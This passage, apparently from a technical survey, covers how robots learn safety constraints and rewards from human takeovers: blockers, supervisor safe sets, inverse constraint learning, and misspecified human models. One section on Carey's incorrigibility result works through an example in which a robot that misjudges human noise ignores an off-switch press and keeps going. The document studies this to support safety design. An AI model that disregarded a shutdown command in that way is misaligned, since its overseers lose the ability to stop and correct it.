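For comparison, the researchers penalized another agent for catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the highest score the agent could earn, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile, yet the agent never stopped causing them. Saunders and colleagues traced this in Pong to forgetting. Once the agent avoids catastrophes, it no longer sees examples of them, and further training gradually makes it forget how to avoid them. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always pick its most likely action, it stopped attempting catastrophes.

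The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that the researchers had trained to seek them out. But the Blocker easily learned to block moves to the bottom of the screen, an arbitrary rule because such moves are harmless in ordinary Pong. Such a classifier learns to block whatever the human blocks, so it learns a safety constraint only if the human blocks for safety.

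Blocking also takes a lot of human time. In Pong, the human needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. That comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. If the agent had already been fairly safe, with one catastrophe in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Later work continues to automate the supervisor's role. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, with a human as a safety backup.

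Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. For example, a paddle can turn back just before the forbidden zone. A fast vehicle needs distance to stop, so its supervisor has to judge in advance whether it will be able to stop before hitting a wall.

### The supervisor's safe set

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, model this judgement. Their supervisor has an internal model of the robot's dynamics, meaning beliefs about how fast it can turn or brake, and uses it to imagine what would happen next. V(s) is the closest that the robot would come to an obstacle from state s if it did its best to avoid it, even under the worst disturbances. The supervisor takes over when

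V(s) ≤ μ + w

Here μ is a safety margin, and w is normally distributed noise with mean 0. The states with V(s) above μ form the supervisor's safe set. This is a kind of threshold model, but unlike RLIF's rule, it applies the threshold to the danger of the state.

The learner must estimate the supervisor's beliefs, the margin and the amount of noise from the states in which takeovers occur. McPherson and colleagues prepare a library of possible beliefs, calculate V at every takeover under each one, and choose the belief that makes the takeovers most likely. If the noise is normally distributed, this is the belief under which the values of V are closest together, and the average of those values is the estimate of the margin.

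For example, suppose a vehicle drives straight at a wall. To stop from speed v with braking b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b). V is then the distance that would be left between the vehicle and the wall after braking. These are three invented takeovers:

| Speed | Distance to the wall at takeover | Distance left if braking is 5 m/s² | Distance left if braking is 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20.5 m | 10.5 m | 0.5 m |
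| 6 m/s | 7.0 m | 3.4 m | −0.2 m |
| 4 m/s | 3.5 m | 1.9 m | 0.3 m |

The values in the last column are much closer together, so the learner concludes that the supervisor believes braking is 2.5 m/s² and keeps a margin of about 0.2 m. The learner needs takeovers at different speeds to conclude this, because a single takeover can fit more than one supervisor. A takeover 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s fits both a supervisor who believes braking is 2.5 m/s² and keeps no margin and one who believes it is 5 m/s² and keeps a margin of 10 m. At 5 m/s, the first would take over 5 m from the wall and the second 12.5 m from it.

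McPherson and colleagues assume that the supervisor is cautious and never overestimates the robot's agility. They want to prevent needless takeovers, in which a person rescues a robot that was about to avoid the obstacle anyway. If the robot turns away at the edge of the supervisor's safe set instead of at the last possible moment, an ideal supervisor will take over only when the robot has failed to detect an obstacle.

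The test used simulated vehicles. Each participant drove one for a minute to get a feel for it, then watched vehicles approach obstacles and marked where they would step in. In the main task, the participant supervised teams of vehicles crossing a screen with ten obstacles. The vehicles had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle. The participant could remove an obstacle to prevent a crash, but lost half as many points for doing so as for a crash.

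The teams used three safe sets. The standard one followed from the vehicle's true dynamics, the learned one came from the participant's own takeovers, and the conservative one doubled the effective size of every obstacle.

| Safe set | Needless takeovers per trial | Predicted, as a share of the standard set's | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 55% | 58% |
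| Conservative | 4.68 | 29% | 37% |

The learned set reduced needless takeovers by 42% (p = 0.0328), but participants did not report significantly more trust in the robots. The conservative set did at least as well, and the difference between the two was not significant. The study therefore shows that supervisors interrupt less when robots keep a greater distance than physics requires, but not that robots need to learn each supervisor's beliefs. The predictions are better evidence for the model, because they were calculated from takeovers that participants had marked beforehand and came fairly close to what happened.

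The experiment also satisfied the danger condition by design, since the points system rewarded taking over only to prevent crashes. The analysis excludes one of the 12 recruits because that person's takeovers implied that the vehicle could turn more sharply than it really could, and supervisors who make this mistake would be the most dangerous to learn from.

### Braking for a wall at 10 m/s

Suppose the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. Its supervisor believes it can brake at only 2.5 m/s² and therefore takes control 20 m from the wall. A learner that doesn't know the supervisor is mistaken could interpret the 20 m as a zone around the wall that the vehicle must never enter, or as the distance at which any vehicle at that speed should brake.

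| Use of the 20 m | Vehicle's braking | Starts braking at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used; the vehicle knows where the wall is | 5 m/s² | 10 m | Stops at the wall |
| Braking point | 5 m/s² | 20 m | Stops 10 m short |
| Forbidden zone | 5 m/s² | 30 m | Stops 20 m short |
| Braking point | 1.25 m/s² | 20 m | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s |
| Forbidden zone | 1.25 m/s² | 60 m | Stops 20 m short |

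If the 20 m is a forbidden zone, the vehicle has to stop before entering it. Its own braking distance is 10 m, so it brakes 30 m from the wall, three times as far away as necessary. It also cannot approach the wall at 1 m/s to load something, although it could stop from that speed within 10 cm. Because the supervisor was cautious about braking, the vehicle has learned the wrong location for the obstacle.

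Reusing the 20 m as a braking point is harmless for the original vehicle and prevents needless takeovers. But a heavy vehicle that brakes at 1.25 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If it starts braking at 20 m, it is still moving at √(10² − 2 × 1.25 × 20) = 7.1 m/s when it reaches the wall.

The same crash would happen if the supervisor moved to the heavy vehicle and still assumed it could brake at 2.5 m/s². They would take over at 20 m and brake as hard as possible, but too late. The log would show no takeover between 40 m and 20 m, even though the crash was already inevitable there, so a learner could mistake that stretch for safe driving.

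### States from which failure is inevitable

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the confusion between an obstacle and the distance needed to avoid it also arises without takeovers, when a learner infers constraints from demonstrations by an expert who never fails. The learner recovers the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failure set, which contains the states where the failure has happened, such as a car touching a tree. For the vehicle with 5 m/s² braking, the tube extends almost 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, but only 2.5 m at 5 m/s.

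The proof starts from the fact that an expert who never hits the tree also never enters the tube, because entering it would mean hitting the tree later. Avoiding the tree and avoiding the tube therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour, so we can't tell from safe demonstrations which of the two the expert was trying to avoid.

The learner then compares the expert with a policy that maximises the same reward without the constraint. This policy acts partly at random, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The learner gives each state the score

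ln(how often the unconstrained policy visits it / how often the expert visits it)

The expert never visits the tube, so the score there is infinite. The theorem assumes that the expert acts partly at random and visits every state outside the tube, so all other scores are finite. The learner therefore marks exactly the states in the tube as forbidden.

Qadri and colleagues tested this using about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle. One version of the car was agile, with strong controls, and the other was sluggish, with weak controls. The learned constraints resembled the separately computed tubes, and the sluggish car's constraint was larger. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle, which may explain why earlier researchers, who often used agile systems, thought they had recovered the obstacle itself.

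The theorem doesn't cover takeovers, because its expert controls the robot and knows how it moves, but part of the argument still applies. A supervisor who steps in just in time to prevent a collision marks the edge of a region that depends on the robot's dynamics, not the edge of the obstacle. The supervisor has only beliefs about those dynamics and may add a margin, so the region is a tube for the robot as they believe it to be. It is too large if they underestimate the robot's brakes and can be too small if they overestimate them. After a timely takeover, nobody can tell which is the case, because nobody finds out what the robot would have done.

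This inference is easier when a program intervenes instead of a person, because the learner can know the program's structure more precisely than the structure of a person's judgement. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robots with safety filters, which alter unsafe actions. Another robot that knows how the filter is structured can observe the altered actions and infer the constraint. The paper gives conditions under which this is possible and proves that its estimate converges.

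Qadri and colleagues also consider a different robot using the learned constraint, assuming that it treats the whole tube as an obstacle and plans with its own dynamics. A more agile robot is then too cautious. A less agile one usually is too, because it adds its own braking distance to a region that already includes the first robot's. This is why the heavy vehicle in the table starts braking at 60 m instead of 40 m. The less agile robot is not too cautious if the constraint was learned from a robot so agile that its tube is no larger than the obstacle. Their analysis does not cover the crash in the table, because the crash happens only if the heavy vehicle reuses the braking point without planning for its own brakes.

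One proposed remedy is to learn a constraint from each of several robots with different dynamics and keep only the states that all of them avoid. Those states should roughly match the obstacle itself. With takeovers, this would work only if the supervisor's beliefs changed with the robot. A supervisor who assumed that every vehicle brakes at 2.5 m/s² would take over 20 m from the wall each time, so the states common to all the robots would still extend 20 m from the wall at that speed.

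### Learning from several tasks

A learner can also infer too strict a constraint from demonstrations because they leave so much out. Suppose an expert has four equally good routes to a goal, and ten demonstrations all follow the same one. The chance of this is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, if every route is allowed, and 1 if the other three are forbidden. Scobee and Sastry point out that when a learner may choose any constraint, the one that best explains the demonstrations always forbids everything the expert did not do.

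They suggest restricting the choice to a library of plausible constraints, as McPherson and colleagues do, or penalising large constraints. Their own algorithm adds one small constraint at a time and stops when the next would explain little more. When run on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, it located the obstacle but also marked three squares of open floor as forbidden. This problem should be less severe with a takeover log, because the log records the steps the agent took without being blocked as well as explicit objections.

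Kim and colleagues instead look for a single constraint that explains the expert's behaviour across several tasks. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is serving food or clearing the table. They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but the experts avoided them, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. With only one task to learn from, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, but with all ten together it recovered approximately the right maze. Learning a constraint for each task separately and combining the ten results did not work.

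The method works only if the reward for each task is known and the robot's dynamics stay the same. According to Kim and colleagues' analysis, identifying a constraint completely takes as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 400 for a grid of 100 squares with four moves each. If new tasks resemble the old ones, far fewer can be enough to keep the agent safe on average. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) has since used the method to train functions that keep a robot within a safe set.

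Comparing tasks could also help an agent learn from takeovers. If the cart's supervisor objects to scraping on every errand but objects to waiting only during urgent deliveries, the learner can keep the rule against scraping and drop the one against waiting. But this comparison removes only what varies between tasks. A supervisor who underestimates the vehicle's brakes will take over 20 m from the wall on every errand, so the error will look like part of the constraint.

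### Constraints that are too strict or too lenient

An agent that stands still may violate no constraints, so a low number of violations can hide an overly strict constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by combining two sources of evidence from safe demonstrations.

The first source of evidence about the constraint is behaviour that would have earned a higher return than the expert's. The learner slightly changes the expert's actions and uses a learned model of the dynamics to predict the result. If the expert was optimal and the predictions are exact, any change that earns a higher return must break the constraint, since the expert would otherwise have made it. The second source is the expert's own behaviour, which should satisfy the mathematical conditions for optimality under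 the constraint.

In five simulated robot tasks, a learner that used only the higher-reward alternatives ranked safe and unsafe states well on average, but it put the boundary between them in the wrong place and rejected every step in the test data. A learner that used only the expert's optimality was usually too permissive. In one task with a four-legged robot, the true constraint allowed 77% of the test steps. The first learner allowed none, the second allowed 99%, and a learner that used both kinds of information allowed 68%.

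The overly strict constraint also kept the agents from doing their tasks. In a running task, an agent trained under it committed no violations in 1,000 steps but scored −3. With the combined constraint, the agent committed 54 violations and scored 2,338. The combined constraint therefore lets the agent do the task, but it is not safe enough to use without supervision.

The learner's model of the dynamics can be wrong too. Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove that, when the form of the constraint is known and certain regularity conditions hold, a small error in the learned dynamics shifts the recovered constraint by at most a roughly proportional amount. In the braking example, the recovered constraint is similarly sensitive to what the learner assumes about the supervisor. Suppose the learner knows that the supervisor keeps no margin but thinks the supervisor assumes braking of 2.75 m/s² instead of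 2.5. It would expect a takeover 18.2 m from the obstacle. Since the takeover comes at 20 m, it would conclude that the obstacle begins 1.8 m in front of the wall.

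## What do wrong thresholds, costs and noise levels do to the result?

A supervisor who follows the assumed formula exactly can still mislead the learner if the threshold δ, effort cost c or noise scale σ differs from the value the researcher assumed. A wrong δ affects only RLIF's guarantee, while a wrong c or σ changes the policy MILE learns.

### A threshold that is too high or too low

In the earlier example, where the better of the supervisor's policies earned 90 and δ was 0.1, the bound of Luo and colleagues guaranteed the agent a return of 88. If the supervisor in fact tolerates losses of 0.5 per step, the last term of the bound is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 10, and the agent may earn as little as 80, though the researcher would still report 88. If the supervisor is stricter than assumed, the guarantee holds but is lower than it needs to be.

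A wrong δ does more damage when someone uses the log to put values on actions. Suppose the delivery cart's supervisor has a threshold δ of 5 and the researcher assumes 2. The supervisor lets the cart wait, so the researcher concludes that waiting loses at most 2, when it really loses 4. If the true threshold is 0.5 and the researcher assumes 5, the supervisor takes over after the cart passes close, and the researcher concludes that passing close loses more than 5, when it really loses 1.

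The threshold model also has a reliability β, and errors in it do little harm. The bound does not contain β, and the proof requires only that β exceeds one half, so that unacceptable actions lead to takeovers more often than acceptable ones. A less reliable supervisor mainly makes learning slower. With β = 0.95, the two takeover rates are 0.95 and 0.05, and with β = 0.6 they are 0.6 and 0.4. Telling the second pair apart with the same confidence takes about a hundred times as many meetings. If β were below one half, the agent would learn to prefer the unacceptable actions.

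### How MILE's cost and noise were set

Korkmaz and Bıyık chose a separate pair of values for each task:

| Task | Effort cost c | Noise scale σ |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 3 | 1 |
| Opening a drawer | 60 | 75 |
| Inserting a peg | 75 | 175 |
| Pressing a button | 150 | 200 |
| Fitting a block into a box (real robot) | 70 | 100 |

These numbers cannot be measurements of effort, because the supervisor in the first four tasks was a program, and interrupting the robot in the button task is no harder for a program than interrupting the spacecraft. Korkmaz and Bıyık explain that their method uses log-probabilities in place of action values, and that the scale of these log-probabilities differs between the policies for different tasks. They adjusted c and σ so that the takeover probabilities would vary smoothly and not cluster near 0 and 1. In simulation, they also tuned c to keep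 takeovers below 30% of steps.

The scale of the log-probabilities depends on how precise a policy is. Suppose a policy for a robot arm chooses movements from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A movement at distance d from the best one then has a log-probability d²/(2s²) lower. For d = 1, the difference is 50 if s is 0.1 and 200 if s is 0.05. Halving s therefore makes the learner treat the same mistake as four times as large, although the supervisor's opinion of it has not changed. A large c partly compensates for this.

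The ratio of c to σ matters too, because it determines how often a supervisor steps in with nothing to gain. When the value gap is zero, the formula gives a takeover probability of 0.1% for the spacecraft and 23% for the button. Korkmaz and Bıyık did not test how their results change when c or σ is wrong, so the effect has to be calculated.

### The cart with the wrong parameters

The cart's supervisor has c = 2 and σ = 2. The learner converts takeover rates back into value gaps as before, but with the c and σ it assumes. The table leaves out scraping a shelf because the learner cannot infer that gap from a realistic log.

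| The cart's move | Takeover rate | Point on the curve | Gap with correct c and σ | Gap assuming σ = 1 | Gap assuming c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass wide | 0.16 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Pass close | 0.31 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Stop and wait | 0.84 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Assuming σ = 1 halves every difference between moves. Waiting appears to be 2 worse than passing wide, when it is actually 4 worse. Assuming c = 0 lowers every gap by 2 but doesn't change the differences between moves. Passing wide then has a gap of −2, which would make it better than the supervisor's own move. This is impossible if the supervisor already chooses the best move.

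Neither error changes the order of the moves or a choice between risky moves. In the wet corridor, for instance, halving all the differences or shifting all the gaps changes both sides of the comparison in the same way, so the cart should still try to pass close only if the chance of a scrape is below 1/3.

The size of the gaps matters when the learner compares them with something it knows from another source. Suppose the cart can't pass wide or close today, but it can take a detour, and the operator knows the detour costs 3. Waiting costs 4, so the cart should take the detour. A learner that assumes σ = 1 estimates the cost of waiting at 2, so the cart waits.

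### What MILE does with the same errors

MILE is more sensitive than this calculation suggests because it turns differences in value between moves into differences in log-probability, so smaller differences make the cart's choices more random. With the correct differences, the cart passes wide 72% of the time and waits about 1% of the time. With the halved differences, it passes wide 57% of the time and waits 8%. If the learner instead assumes σ = 4, the differences double, and the cart passes wide 88% of the time. Overestimating the supervisor's noise makes the cart more decisive because a noisy person's takeover rates would differ this much only if the moves differed greatly in value.

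These figures describe what the takeover part of the loss would favour on its own. The other part trains the policy to imitate the supervisor's corrections and contains neither c nor σ, so it pulls the policy back towards 72%. Where the final policy falls between the two depends on the weight λ and the number of corrections in the log.

The simple calculation can compensate for a wrong c by shifting every gap. MILE cannot, because its gaps are differences between log-probabilities, so the gap between the cart's most likely move and itself is always zero. Suppose the supervisor is certain that the cart will pass wide. Under the full formula, which averages over the corrections the supervisor might have in mind, the true takeover rate is 0.13. With c = 0 and σ = 2, no policy over the four moves brings the predicted rate below about 0.39, whatever the mental model. In the closest fit, the cart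 passes wide 58% of the time and makes each of the other moves, including scraping a shelf, 14% of the time.

If a learner underestimates the effort of taking over, takeovers will be rarer than it predicts, and it can wrongly infer that the supervisor doesn't have clear preferences. The corrections would again counteract this, and tuning c for each task presumably kept Korkmaz and Bıyık away from such extreme cases. Someone applying the method to a new task would have to do the same tuning without a simulated supervisor to check it against.

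### One cost for two corridors

In the earlier example of two corridors, the busy supervisor has c = 6. A learner that assumes c = 2 in both corridors gets the busy one wrong:

| The cart's move | True gap | Inferred gap, attentive supervisor | Inferred gap, busy supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass wide | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Pass close | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Stop and wait | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Waiting in the busy supervisor's corridor appears to lose nothing. The differences within that corridor are still correct. But an engineer who used the inferred gaps to decide where to train the cart more would skip that corridor, even if the cart waited at every meeting there and lost 4 each time. So a model of the supervisor improves on the bare takeover penalty here only if it has the right cost for each place.

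If the log doesn't record which supervisor was on duty, the learner has to pool the data from both. With equal numbers of meetings, the pooled takeover rates are 0.08 for passing wide, 0.16 for passing close and 0.50 for waiting. The learner then infers differences from passing wide of 0.8 for passing close and 2.8 for waiting, instead of the true 1 and 4. The variation in effort looks like extra noise, but it also changes the ratio between the two differences from 4 to 3.5, so no single correction to σ would correct both differences.

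### Supervisors with poor judgement

A supervisor with poor judgement steps in at the wrong moments and so changes RLIF's data, which a wrong δ in the analysis does not do. Luo and colleagues tested the effect of poor judgement with Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk forward. The simulated supervisor judged the robot with one of three reference value functions, trained on data from walkers that scored about 110, 60 and 10.

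| Supervisor's own walking | Good reference values | Medium reference values | Poor reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (about 110) | 109 | 86 | 79 |
| Middling | 100 | 71 | 39 |
| Weak (about 20) | 103 | 67 | 34 |

With the weak supervisor, the agent's score falls from 103 to 67 to 34 as the supervisor's judgement of when to take over gets worse. A score of 34 is still above the supervisor's own 20, but below the 44 from plain imitation of the starting demonstrations. Badly timed takeovers may therefore be worse than none, although the two methods use different algorithms, which could also explain the gap.

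The strong supervisor's row is harder to reconcile with the theory. The bound takes the smaller of two shortfalls, one for the supervisor's judgement and one for their driving, so good driving should be enough. Yet the score fell to 79 with poor reference values and varied widely between runs (±50). The theorem's assumption that supervisors never object to their own actions probably fails here, since a value function trained on data from a very poor walker may well give skilled walking low ratings.

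### Why random takeovers sometimes work

The same experiments included a supervisor who stepped in at random. In the most intrusive version, which kept the supervisor in control for about 85% of steps, the agent got control back only briefly before the next takeover. Random timing carries no information about which actions are bad, so a method that learns from timing should fail. On Walker2d, it failed only when the supervisor was a poor walker:

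| Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers based on value | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |

Luo and colleagues do not explain why RLIF scored well with strong supervisors, but the set-up suggests a reason. In this experiment, only the agent's steps are penalised, and the supervisor's steps always get a reward of zero. The agent therefore does better, on average, by acting like the supervisor, regardless of when the takeovers happen. In effect, RLIF imitates whoever takes control. The last column supports this, since HG-DAgger, which only imitates, got almost the same scores from random takeovers.

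RLIF's starting data included 10 expert runs for Walker2d and 50 each for the hopping and pen-turning tasks, and these probably matter as well. On the hopping task, RLIF with random takeovers scored 75 even when the supervisor's own score was about 15, so it can't have been copying the supervisor alone. On the pen-turning task, however, random takeovers gave success rates of only 28% to 43%, compared with 64% to 88% for takeovers based on value. Putting random penalties on the supervisor's steps too, or starting without the expert runs, would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the good scores should disappear.

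A high score with a skilled supervisor is weak evidence that the takeover model is right. The comparison using an unskilled supervisor with good judgement separates the explanations, because value-based timing gave a score of 103 and random timing gave 19.

### When a small error stays small

The cart has only four moves and a formula of known shape. The more general question is whether a slightly wrong model of the human always leads to a slightly wrong reward. Most of the theory on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions. That theory is relevant here because deciding to take over is also an action.

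*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains a discouraging result and an encouraging one. The discouraging result is that, with continuous actions, a human model can be almost exactly right in every state and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves as the model predicts except at the exact actions in the dataset. In the paper's example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has to infer whether they prefer low or high numbers. The person prefers low numbers but overvalues a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. The learner observes a choice of 1 and infers a strong preference for high numbers. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts.

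Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely. The construction also depends on confining a large distortion to a tiny interval of actions, so it could affect corrections made with a joystick. It doesn't apply to the decision whether to take over, because that decision has only two options, and a model that is nearly right about the probabilities can't be badly wrong about either one.

Their encouraging answer is a bound:

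expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/k) × average divergence between the assumed and true behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and k measures how sharply the behaviour responds to the reward. Improving the human model enough to halve the divergence also halves the bound on the squared error. The bound requires that a single reward fits the true behaviour best and that the behaviour is "strongly log-concave" in the reward's parameters. Roughly, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards by at least k everywhere as a parameter changes. Once an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it therefore cannot become more likely again as the parameter keeps rising. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which a natural policy breaks this rule, because moving up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not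 between 4 and 6.

The noisy-rational takeover formula curves in the required direction, but only slightly when takeovers are nearly certain. For the cart's supervisor, if the learner knows that the gap lies between 0 and 4, k is 0.093 and the bound multiplies the divergence by about 22. If the gap could be as large as 10, k falls to 0.00013 and the multiplier rises to about 15,000. The bound is then useless, for the same reason that the learner cannot tell from the log how bad a scrape is.

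The paper's experiments gave better results than the worst case. In one, 10 people demonstrated a lunar landing game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a network to imitate these people and treated it as the true human. As they moved the learner's model of the human from near-perfect play towards this network, the error in the inferred location of the landing pad shrank, with no sign of sudden failures. However, the learner had to infer only that one number, and learning from a takeover log usually requires inferring many more.

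### When a small error becomes large

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring errors by the distance between parameters, because doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but changes no decision, while a tiny reward and its exact opposite are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. They use a distance based on how the two rewards rank all possible policies. It is 0 if the rankings agree, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

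By this measure, they prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee that a small error in the observed behaviour causes only a small error in the reward. Suppose the cart's supervisor prefers it to pass on the left, but only by 0.02. With c = 2 and σ = 2, the takeover rates for left and right differ by about a quarter of a percentage point, so a slightly wrong model can reverse the inferred preference. Ruling out small rewards does not help, because large rewards can cancel out over time and leave only a tiny difference between policies.

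The paper's result on discounting is more worrying in practice, because assuming even a slightly wrong discount γ can make the inferred reward at least as far from the truth as an unrelated one. Suppose the supervisor discounts at 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98. Take any reward, add 980 for arriving at a charging point and subtract 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. At a discount of 0.98, these changes cancel (980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0), so the learner cannot tell the new reward from the old one. At 0.99, they leave a loss of 10, enough to make the cart avoid the charging point. Larger numbers in the same ratio produce larger losses. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for wrong assumptions about how actions affect the world.

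A wrong noise level is the exception, because a Boltzmann learner that assumes one only multiplies all the rewards by a constant, which leaves every ranking of policies unchanged. Similarly, a wrong σ in the cart example halved the differences and kept the order. MILE, however, has a fixed noise level in its Boltzmann formula for choosing a correction and a separate one, σ, for the decision to take over. If σ is wrong, the timing of takeovers and the corrections imply different scales for the same values, and the training has to compromise between them.

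The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues assume a unique answer and a reward with a few parameters, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and require a guarantee that holds even for the worst one. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still among them. A learner that infers three or four weights from takeovers is therefore closer to the setting of the linear bound, and one that fits a neural network to the log is closer to the setting of the negative results.

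### The right kind of error in the model

Chan and colleagues compared learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong amount of it with learners that treated every person as noisily rational. Their small random environments had 64 possible rewards, so a learner that ignored the data would give the true reward a probability of 1/64. Learners that wrongly assumed noisy rationality sometimes gave it a lower probability than that.

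In one grid, a small reward lies nearby and a larger one lies further away. A person who looks only four steps ahead never considers the larger reward and goes to the small one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more. A learner that models the person as short-sighted often avoids this mistake, even if it assumes the wrong number of steps. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness, a steep discount instead of the person's actual fixed horizon, gave better results than assuming noisy rationality.

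For takeovers, this suggests that including an effort cost with a rough value is better than leaving it out. The evidence is indirect because the tests used simulated people, none of whom was supervising a robot.

### Options the supervisor did not have

A learner can have the correct formula, cost and noise level and still be wrong about what the supervisor was able to do. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, using the framework of Jeon and colleagues. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

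Suppose the delivery cart is about to scrape a shelf, and its supervisor, who has only a stop button, presses it to make the cart wait. A learner that assumes the supervisor could also have steered will wrongly infer that they preferred waiting to passing wide. Under the cart's true values, a Boltzmann supervisor with full control would choose to wait only about 1% of the time, so the learner will treat the stop as strong evidence against those values.

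In the grid experiments of Freedman and colleagues, the harm from misjudging the human's options depended on whether those options included the best one. If both the human's real set and the robot's assumed set included it, other errors in the assumed set could help as well as hurt. They prove that these effects cancel on average if the human would make the same choice from either set and each mismatch is as likely as the same mismatch with the two sets swapped. The average effect of extra options in the robot's set is then equal and opposite to that of missing ones.

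The worst results came when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could choose the best option, and the person also had options that the robot had left out. The average loss in these cases was small, but some losses were about ten times as large as the worst ones in neighbouring categories. In another example, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through some lava, and the robot drew the wrong conclusion about what they valued. Recording which controls the supervisor had at each moment is a sensible precaution for an agent that learns from takeovers, and it takes almost no effort.

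### A stop command that looks like a mistake

Besides producing a wrong reward or policy, a wrong model can affect whether a robot obeys. In his 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey studies robots that try to maximise a person's reward while still learning what it is. Such a robot has a reason to obey a shutdown command as long as it can learn something from the command about which actions are good. Carey shows that programming errors in the robot's reward function or initial beliefs can remove this reason, and the robot then carries on despite the command.

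A wrong noise level can have the same effect. In the earlier off-switch example, a robot gives a shortcut a 75% chance of being worth 4 and a 25% chance of being worth −6. Suppose the human presses the switch, and the robot is able to ignore it:

| Noise the robot assumes | Chance that the shortcut is bad, after the press | Expected value of carrying on | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight (b = 2) | 73% | −3.3 | Stops |
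| Heavy (b = 10) | 35% | 0.5 | Carries on |

If the human is in fact only slightly noisy, the second robot has mistaken a well-founded command for an accidental press. If it treated a second press as independent evidence, it would raise its estimate of the chance of a bad shortcut to 46% and stop. But a robot whose designer had left out the possibility of a negative value would never stop, however often the human pressed the switch, because each press can only shift its beliefs among the possibilities it started with.

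Designers could give the robot broad initial beliefs, so that enough evidence can always change them. This avoids leaving out the true possibility, but a wrong noise level can still delay the robot's response, and ignoring even one command may be unacceptable. The robot could also look for signs that its model is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it fall back on a safe default when it observes a choice its model rules out. This would catch such a command, but not one that the model treats as a plausible mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a 2017 paper by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, also studies how robots can detect a wrong model and recommends erring on the side of obedience.

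Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on fewer assumptions, such as one small, verified component, so that it works even if the rest of the robot's model is wrong. Many takeovers already work this way. A safety driver who grabs the wheel controls the car regardless of what its software has inferred. Carey's argument therefore applies mainly to systems that receive a stop command as a message and have to act on it themselves.

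A robot that always obeys will also obey mistaken commands. In the shortcut example, obeying a heavily noisy human loses the robot only about 0.2 on average, while obeying a slightly noisy one gains it about 1.1. A designer who doesn't know which kind of human will hold the switch would do better to make the robot obey, unless heavy noise is more than about five times as likely as slight noise.

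## What happens when real supervisors fit none of the models?

A supervisor may also follow a rule that no choice of δ, c or σ can reproduce. In both the threshold and noisy-rational models, the chance of a takeover depends only on the current state and the action the robot is taking or seems about to take. Neither model can represent someone who loses patience after watching a robot fumble for five seconds, because that reaction depends on what the robot did earlier.

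Teegavarapu and colleagues looked for such reactions in eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely. Each participant supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, with the human in control for about 40,000 of them. The researchers judged the actions using the value function of a separately trained policy that did each task well.

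The ratio of the value of the robot's action to the value of the best action in the same state was almost the same whether or not the person was about to take over. The robot's recent progress separated the two cases better. For every participant and every task, the value of the robot's state had typically levelled off or dropped before a takeover.

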